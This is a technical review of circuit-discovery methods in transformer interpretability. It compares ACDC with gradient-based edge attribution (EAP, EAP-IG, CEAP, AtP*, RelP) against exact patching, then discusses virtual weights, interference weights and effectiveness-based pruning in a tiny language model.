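| Docstring | 37 | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC ranked first on all three tasks with KL divergence as the metric, but last on two of the tasks with their own metrics, such as the logit difference.

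Later that year, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same tasks. They used the task metrics for EAP because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero on the clean run. They published the curves but did not state the areas under them. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods, but they did not run subnetwork probing or the head importance score, relying instead on ACDC having already beaten both. Because ACDC also beat EAP on the third task, their results do not show how EAP compares with the other two methods there.

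Syed and colleagues gave no running times, so the evidence that EAP is fast comes from counting passes. They measured the exact effect of patching every edge only in the small Docstring model, because doing so in GPT-2 Small took too much compute. They also wrote that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This overstates EAP's advantage, because ACDC tests each edge at most once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

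Surprisingly, EAP did better than ACDC, even though EAP only approximates patching and ACDC uses real patching. On Docstring, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and, by Syed and colleagues' estimate, overstated those effects about twofold. However, doubling every score would not change the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. The largest scores also mostly fell on the expected edges. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues recommended running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps, which gave better results on Docstring than EAP alone.

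These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau attributes ACDC's fame less to the algorithm than to the idea that researchers could automate circuit discovery and test the results against known circuits. Seth and colleagues still include both ACDC and EAP in their 2026 software library, but recommend EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points, as the default.

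### Agreement with a hand-found circuit is not faithfulness

The hand-found circuits were an unreliable standard, and Conmy and colleagues themselves warned that they probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked important ones. Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as groups of heads. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next. Many of the 1,041 "correct" edges were therefore included by this rule, without anyone having shown that they matter.

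The Docstring circuit was worse. Its discoverers had proposed the edges but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-edge circuit with everything else corrupted, its mean logit difference was −1.6, meaning that on average it favoured a wrong answer. The full model scored +0.48, and a 98-edge circuit that ACDC found by optimising the logit difference scored +0.32. If methods were judged by overlap with the proposed circuit, one that reproduced the unfaithful 37 edges exactly would get a perfect score, while the more faithful circuit would score lower because of its extra edges.

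One way around this is to use networks whose circuits are known in advance. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it cut edges by zeroing them, but the areas under the curve fell to 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted activations instead. The result therefore depended heavily on the type of ablation, even though the correct circuits were known.

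Overlap also gives every node or edge the same weight, which would be a weakness even if the hand-found circuits were perfect. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on a task where the model has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. They compared each method's circuit, at about 250 edges, with one built from exact patching scores. The EAP circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful. They attribute this mainly to one edge missing from the EAP circuit, which connects the input embedding to the first MLP layer.

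Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show whether one circuit is more faithful on the other's task than the reverse. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming the country of a given capital with the circuit for naming the category of a given thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their node overlap was 0.58 (the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

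Testing faithfulness directly avoids these problems. It also works for behaviours that nobody has analysed yet, because it needs no hand-found circuit. Hanna and colleagues still see one possible use for overlap. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, and comparing it with a reliable reference circuit would show what it omits.

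## When do activation-based gradient scores mislead, and what corrects them?

EAP multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the derivative of the metric at the clean input. The change in activation is exact, so for a single pair of inputs any error comes from the derivative. Patching can move the network far enough from the clean input that the metric responds differently. Most corrections therefore keep the change in activation and replace the derivative with a more representative slope.

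### How one slope can be wrong

In each row below, an edge carries a single number, and the metric is a simple function of that number. Patching changes the number from e to e′. The EAP estimate is the metric's slope at the clean value e, multiplied by (e′ − e).

| Problem | Metric | Clean e | Corrupted e′ | Slope at e | EAP estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the clean input | min(e, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
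| Divergence from the clean output | (e − 2)² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Saturated attention | 1/(1 + exp(−e)) | 10 | −10 | 0.000045 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
| Curvature | e(4 − e) | 1 | 4 | 2 | +6 | −3 |
| Opposing routes | e − e²/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the metric has reached a ceiling, so a small change to e doesn't affect it. EAP therefore gives the edge a score of zero, although corrupting the edge would lower the metric by 1. Weight gradients contain the same slope, so they are also zero here.

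The second row behaves like the KL divergence from the model's clean output, which has its minimum at the clean input. The slope there is zero for every edge, so EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric.

The third row concerns attention. A head converts its query-key match scores into attention weights with softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. With two positions, the weight on the first depends only on the difference e between their scores. Changing e from 10 to −10 moves almost all of the attention from the first position to the second, but EAP predicts about a thousandth of that change.

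In the fourth row, the slope is large but has the wrong sign for the full change. LayerNorm is one source of curvature in transformers. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Nanda blames LayerNorm and the stream's large activations for the poor estimates when patching replaces the whole stream.

In the last row, the edge adds e to the metric directly and subtracts e²/2 through a later component. At e = 1, the slopes along these two routes are +1 and −1, so they cancel. Corrupting the edge removes 1 along the first route but restores only 0.5 along the second, so the metric still falls by 0.5.

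Sometimes the cancellation is real, and a better slope won't remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. In a small language model judging film reviews, patching one trained direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. An edge's score also sums over hundreds of coordinates, so a small score can be correct even when it contains large parts that cancel.

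### Averaging the slope between the two inputs

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and takes the average. It borrows this idea from integrated gradients, a method for scoring input features. Let x and x′ be the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) of the clean and corrupted sentences. The blended inputs are

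xₖ = x′ + (k/K)(x − x′), for k = 1, 2, …, K

and the score is

(e′ − e) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂m/∂s at xₖ

The network can process a blend of the vectors for "John" and "Sally" like any other vector, even though the blend is not a word. With K = 1, the only point is the clean input, and the score is the same as the EAP score.

In the first row of the table, the slope is 1 when e is between 0 and 1, and 0 when e is between 1 and 3, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, the exact effect. In the second row, the average slope is −2, which gives +4, also exact. When only one number changes, the average slope times that change equals the effect, provided the average uses enough points.

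KL divergence therefore becomes usable, because its slope is zero only at the clean end. It still causes numerical problems in some models. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that Pythia-160M sometimes gives a token a probability so small that it is rounded to zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

EAP-IG needs K gradient computations instead of one. Hanna and colleagues used K = 5 and found that any K above 2 gave similarly faithful circuits on the three tasks they checked.

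#### Blending inputs or blending activations

Blending the clean and corrupted inputs changes every activation in the network at once, so the slope for one edge is measured while everything else is partly corrupted too. In 2024, Marks and colleagues proposed blending a component's own clean and corrupted activations instead, leaving the input clean. With enough steps, this gives the exact effect of patching that component alone.

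Changing an early component also changes the later ones, so the method has to process the layers one after another. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP layers in total, so five steps for each would take 120 gradient computations instead of five. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced about equally faithful circuits.

A simpler method averages just two slopes, one from the clean input and one from the corrupted input. In the first row of the table, it gives −1.5 instead of −1, which is rough but much better than 0. EAP-IG with five steps beat this method on only one of six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the slope anywhere other than at the clean input.

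#### What EAP-IG improved

The six tasks, all on GPT-2 Small, were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, naming a capital's country, naming a thing's category, and gender bias (whether the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he"). On agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of their heads had no incoming edges, and removing such dead ends left the 100- and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP-IG avoided this failure and also raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 on capitals and by about 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits.

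It didn't help on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG succeeds by identifying the most important edges, rather than by accurately estimating every edge's effect. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, higher than EAP's, and it usually identified more of the top 50 edges. But its errors were generally only slightly smaller than EAP's, by a tiny amount compared with the errors themselves, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did. Since most edges hardly matter to a circuit, getting the few with the largest effects right matters more than ordering the rest.

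### Other paths and other weightings

A straight line between the inputs can spend much of its length where the metric is flat. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found this for an edge on IOI, where the slope was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the line. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses its path as it goes. It starts at the clean input and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the model's output F closest, fastest, to its corrupted output:

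next point = current point − g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of ‖F(current point) − F(x′)‖². Dividing g by its own length ‖g‖ gives every step a length of 1. The score is then (e′ − e) times the average slope at the points visited, as in EAP-IG.

The theoretical case for this is weak. The true effect depends partly on the flat stretches. In the first row of the table, a path that visited only the steep part between 0 and 1 would have an average slope of 1 and give an estimated effect of −3 instead of −1. Multiplying an average slope by the total change is also exact only for a straight path with even steps, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted input.

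The experiments are more encouraging. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 97.5% of the edges removed, EAP-GP reached a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. With 99% removed, EAP-IG was slightly ahead of EAP-GP, 42.5% to 41.1%. EAP-GP had its largest lead over EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement, 36.7% to 13.8% with 99% of the edges removed. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods were within two percentage points of each other on IOI with 97.6% removed, but EAP-GP kept a clear lead on naming categories. Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-GP with five steps, each of which needs an extra forward and backward pass to find the next point. Its IOI run took 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP.

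CEAP keeps the straight line but changes how much each slope counts. EAP-IG weights all K slopes equally, as if the edge's activation changed by the same amount at every step. In practice it may barely change during one step and jump during the next. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply each slope by the change that occurs during that step:

CEAP score = Σₖ (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ) · ∂m/∂s at xₖ, for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

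Here eₖ is the value the edge carries on the blended input xₖ. The sum is a discrete form of conductance, a 2019 extension of integrated gradients to internal activations. It runs from the corrupted input to the clean one, so its sign is opposite to EAP's. This doesn't affect a ranking by absolute value.

The argument for CEAP rests on a property called additive order preservation. Suppose the metric is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the metric more than patching another, the first should have the higher absolute score. Conductance always satisfies this, because for a sum of branches it equals each branch's exact effect. EAP-IG's score can fail, as in this branch from the proof:

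| Part of the path | Change in activation | Slope of the metric | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The branch's true effect is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second branch changes by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, so its true effect and its EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first branch higher, although the second matters more. (The published proof gives both scores as three times these values, which doesn't change their order.)

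A transformer's components feed into each other, so its metric is not a sum of separate branches, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole network. Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG, using 200 steps for each, on agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits were as stable as EAP-IG's or more stable across samples of prompts, but were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP did better on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results on the other two tasks were inconclusive. The two methods take about the same compute for the same number of steps.

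### Recomputing attention or freezing it

Kramár and colleagues identified two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. Their method, AtP*, has a fix for each.

The first fix is for saturated attention. A head's query and key affect the output only through the attention weights, and softmax is easy to compute. AtP* therefore works out the new attention weights a′ exactly and uses a slope only for what happens afterwards:

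effect of patching a query or key ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

In the third row of the first table, the metric is the attention weight itself, so this estimate is exact. The fix recomputes the attention weights for each patched query or key but doesn't rerun the rest of the network.

The second fix is for opposing routes. AtP* runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the last row of the table, blocking the layer that subtracts e²/2 leaves an estimated effect of −1 along the direct route, so the average is no longer zero.

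Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching clearly outperformed the other fast approximations they studied, and that AtP* improved on it significantly. They also give a method for bounding the probability that AtP* has still missed an important component.

Relevance patching (RelP) takes almost the opposite approach to attention. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the slope with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the model's output backwards and divides it among the components that produced it. For an edge the score becomes (e′ − e) · ρ. Computing ρ takes one backward pass with modified rules:

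- For LayerNorm, treat the number that rescales the stream as a constant.
- For a neuron's nonlinear function, write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant.
- For attention, treat the attention weights as constants.
- Where the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, halve the gradient.

The second rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For min(e, 1) at e = 3, the ratio is 1/3, so the estimated effect of a corrupted value of 0 is −1, which is exact. For a corrupted value of 2, the exact effect is 0, as EAP predicts, but the ratio gives −1/3. The rule works best when the corrupted activation is close to zero.

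The halving rule prevents double counting. If two signals are 2x and 3x, their product at x = 1 is 6, but its derivative is 12, because both factors grow with x. Multiplying x by the derivative would attribute 12 units of output to x when the output is only 6.

Freezing attention removes the saturated slope, but it also stops gradients from passing through the attention pattern, so a strict application of the rule gives every edge into a query or key a score of zero. This is a serious omission for IOI, where some heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend. It may also partly explain why RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs than elsewhere.

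Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI pairs in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They scored whole components instead of edges. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each type of model.

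### A few hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The choice of score can also affect how small a circuit appears. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas about 100 features from a sparse autoencoder (an extra network trained to split activations into more interpretable parts) accounted for most of the behaviour. Results like this encouraged the view that individual neurons are a poor unit for circuits.

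Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* with two changes to the method. First, they scored the activations of the neurons inside each MLP layer. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons, although that output is a mixture of the inner activations. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP.

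They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" rather than "has". For each pattern they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others, replacing everything outside it with average activations. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and still needed more neurons. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of around 100 neurons to control the behaviour. These totals count a neuron separately at each token position. They also don't describe the entire mechanism, because the evaluation leaves attention intact when it compares MLP neurons.

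Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. RelP did best when they blocked gradients through the MLP layers between the two neurons of each edge, so that the edge's score measured only one neuron's direct effect on the other.

They also tested individual neurons by changing their activations. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", adjusting one high-scoring neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, a large and specific effect.

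### Edges that matter only together

All of these methods give each edge a single number, which can't describe how edges interact. Suppose edges a and b each carry 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first row below, either edge alone keeps the metric at 1, but in the second, both edges must be present to do so.

| Metric | Exact effect of cutting one edge | Exact effect of cutting both | EAP score of each edge | EAP-IG score of each edge, many steps |
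|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ab | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

EAP and exact patching of one edge at a time both miss the two edges in the first row. EAP-IG finds them because blending the inputs weakens both edges together, so each starts to affect the output as the other, its backup, weakens. This may help explain why, on a category-naming task, Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from EAP-IG with KL divergence than from exact patching scores. They suggest an explanation less favorable to EAP-IG, that its circuit left out heads that work against the right answer.

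But EAP-IG gives the same scores in both rows, even though we can safely drop one of the edges in the first row and neither in the second. CEAP gives the same scores as EAP-IG here, and so does RelP, because of its halving rule. Blending only an edge's own activation gives the exact single-edge effects, 0 and −1, so it misses the backups again.

Activation-based gradient scores become less reliable as more edges are cut. Wu and colleagues point out that once all the edges outside a circuit are patched, the activations inside it no longer follow the path EAP-IG or CEAP used to compute the scores. They suggest that the resulting errors, which are hard to measure, may outweigh CEAP's theoretical advantage. ACDC reduces this mismatch by leaving earlier cuts in place as it tests further edges. Rescoring the remaining edges after each round of cuts would also reduce it, but each round needs more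 passes through the network.

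## Can a circuit be read from the weights alone?

Activation-based scores describe how a network behaves on the inputs we run through it. The weights are the same for every input, so a circuit read from them would describe the network in general. We could also find it without choosing corrupted inputs or running the network.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* illustrates the limits of experiments on single inputs. Its examples concern features, which are directions in a model's activations that each track a recognisable property of the text. Suppose patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. We still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether other sentences with Polish surnames would not. Testing more sentences helps, but the results cover only the sentences we test. The weights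 into the later feature show everything that can directly activate it.

Weight scores are limited because they give the same circuit for every task. We can narrow the search by choosing an endpoint, such as the logit for "Mary", and following large weights backwards from it. But this finds everything that could raise the logit on some input, and most of that has nothing to do with sentences about Mary and John.

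### Virtual weights

A transformer's trained weights connect each component to the residual stream, not to other components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to recover the connections between components. Because the stream only adds things up, we can multiply the matrix that an earlier layer writes with by the matrix that a later layer reads with:

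virtual weights = W_in (later layer) × W_out (earlier layer)

The dot product between two transcoder units, described earlier, is one entry in a product like this. The calculation ignores LayerNorm, whose rescaling varies with the input.

In the simplest case, we multiply the matrix that embeds tokens by the matrix that produces the logits. Each entry of the product gives one token's direct effect on the logit for another token coming next. This path can store, for example, the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". We can also multiply the embeddings by a transcoder feature's encoder vector, which shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary directly activates that feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests, without looking at any example text, that the feature responds to surnames.

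An attention head has two such tables. One shows which tokens the head attends to from each token, and the other shows how an attended token changes the logits. Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain mistakes that small one-layer models make. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its effect on the next word depends only on "keep".

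For an edge between two heads, Elhage and colleagues reduced the whole table of virtual weights to one number:

composition = ‖W_later W_earlier‖ / (‖W_later‖ ‖W_earlier‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula gives a weight score to an edge that has no weight of its own. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the score, minus its expected value for random matrices, linked a head that attends to the previous token with several induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. The heads' attention patterns on repeated random tokens confirmed this reading. However, a software error had made the published score measure something narrower than the formula above. The corrected score also linked two of the induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

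Language models can now do some of this analysis. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English, and let it do calculations on the weights in Python. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that copies tokens, which was identified separately by experiment. But it also named English as the training language every time, which was wrong for two of the three models. In the experiment Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts, on different networks.

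Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split between structure and meaning in image classifiers. One classifier sorted small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, four of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude, this time without tools, still grouped those four outputs together, but it named them according to the standard class order, so all four names were wrong. This was a single run, but in general weights can show which outputs belong together without showing what they stand for. Virtual weights between tokens are easier to read because we already know what the tokens are.

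### Why useless connections can have large weights

The bigger obstacle is that many large virtual weights do nothing useful. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are components communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models therefore represent features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

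To see what this does to the weights, suppose a network has to pass five features through two dimensions and recover each one on the other side. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other four. Two dimensions don't have room for five perpendicular directions, so the network can spread them out evenly like the points of a pentagon. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them:

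- 1 from each feature to its own output
- 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours
- −0.81 to the outputs of the two features further away.

The last two are interference weights. The network has 25 virtual weights but only ten trained numbers (two coordinates for each feature), so it can't set them all independently. It can still work well when only one feature is active, because a function that turns negative values into zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31. The interference causes serious errors only when several features are active at once, so the arrangement suits features that rarely occur together.

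The −0.81 is almost as large as the useful weight of 1. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained larger networks of this kind. They trained one with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a second design, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of useful connections, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff on size could separate them.

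Olah and colleagues define interference either as the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the network would have with enough room, or as any weight that can be removed without raising the loss. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained language model because nobody knows the model's ideal weights.

Whether a circuit should include interference weights depends on the circuit's purpose. These weights are a real part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that make a model fail. A circuit without them may be a better description of what training was selecting for than of what the model does on unusual inputs.

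### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no LayerNorm, so every virtual weight is an exact product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and tracked its remaining error separately. They wrote out every virtual weight between the model's 4,096 tokens, 1,024 text positions, transcoder features and output logits.

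| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
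| Which tokens and positions attend to which | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of trained parameters.

In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the circuit from the largest weights would therefore start with a connection that can only make the predictions worse.

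### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the weight. The slope of this divergence is zero at the full model, so they use its curvature, known as the Fisher information. For a virtual weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, this gives

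effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. If s is always 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, almost 180 times as much. Like the patching estimate, this score combines weight, activation and sensitivity, so it isn't strictly a weight score. It needs no corrupted input, but Turner and colleagues averaged it over 537 million tokens of text.

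Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we remove the weight. A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. For a weight to a logit, the change in loss at each position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × [1 if the token is the correct next one, otherwise 0]

The second term is always zero for "utions" after "IN", because "utions" is never correct there. The first term is negative whenever sw is positive. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss every time "IN" occurs, so the weight is harmful by definition.

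The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model almost always make "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often. Ranking by size separates the weights poorly here because many have similar sizes. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest.

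Effectiveness can't entirely replace helpfulness. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and only the very most effective were all helpful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computation for weights that don't lead straight to the logits. It is also noisy, since the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

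### When the largest weights are the right ones

Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. So a weight score can work well for one feature and fail for another, and we can't tell which will happen from the sizes of the weights alone.

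A feature for the ends of French and other European words falls between these cases. Its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness lowers their rank but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. Another feature activates on line breaks within lists of declarations in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. Attention also supplies evidence that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens outweigh this evidence there, so the feature activates strongly only at line breaks. The direct weight from the line-break token is positive but small,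 so it would be easy to miss in a ranking by size.

### How much of the model can go?

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a small, readable network. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
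| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction, and 0.070 means about 7% less. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage than the other method at every level of pruning. The same was true within each type of connection, except for negative weights from features to logits. This is fairly strong evidence against using weight size as a general score, because both methods pruned the same weights of the same model and differed only in the ranking.

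Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing 99% brings the count down to roughly the original model's size but makes the predictions much worse.

A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent were helpful even when counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero. Under a more lenient standard, which preserves most of the total helpfulness instead of every helpful weight, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total, but 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they ignore interactions between weights.

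Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units but few between another. For instance, if the model treats all French tokens alike, a single unit for "French token" could replace thousands of separate weights. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

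Two details limit how far the result extends to circuits for single tasks. The loss covers all the text the model predicts, so a weight that helps only with Java code counts as helpful, even though a circuit for subject-verb agreement could leave it out. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Models trained to keep most of their weights at zero avoid part of the problem.

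### Weighting by how often features are active together

Scoring every virtual weight by its effect on the output is impractical in a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs. A compromise that takes less compute is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that reflects how often the two features it connects are active together. Turner and colleagues had found evidence that this might help. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

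Let V be the virtual weight, a the activation of the source feature and b the activation of the target. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Anthropic researchers adopted from the transcoder work, is

ERA = V × average of (a where b > 0, otherwise 0)

The target-weighted version, TWERA, is

TWERA = V × (average of ab) / (average of b)

ERA averages the source's contribution to the target over all tokens, counting the contribution as zero where the target is inactive, so it favours targets that are often active. TWERA averages the source's activation over only the tokens where the target is active, giving more weight to those where the target is more strongly active. In the following made-up example, the target's activation is 4 whenever it is active.

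| Virtual weight | Target active on | Source activation when target is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% of tokens | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% of tokens | 2 half of the time, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% of tokens | 2 half of the time, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both scores discard the large weight in the first row, which never has any effect. ERA scores the third connection 50 times as high as the second, while TWERA scores them equally. Both need activations but no corrupted inputs, as effectiveness does. Both also depend on the text we average over. Averaging over the sentences of one task would make them specific to that task, but they would lose the generality that made weights attractive.

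Olah and colleagues tested simple scores of this kind in their toy model, where they could measure each weight's effect on the loss. The scores did not cleanly recover every useful weight. The results looked more promising when a missed weight counted in proportion to its effect on the loss, because many of the useful weights have very little effect. In the one-layer language model, Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gave results quite similar to a score based on expected attribution. They regard their own measure as only a modest improvement.

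Inhibition is the main effect that ERA and TWERA miss. Suppose a source contributes −3 to a feature, bringing its total input to −1, so the feature stays inactive. Without the source, the input would be +2 and the feature could activate. If the source always has this effect, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem when they compute effectiveness for a weight into a feature, because they recalculate the feature's activation with the weight removed.

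## Why does scoring by weight gradients miss edges, and when does it work?

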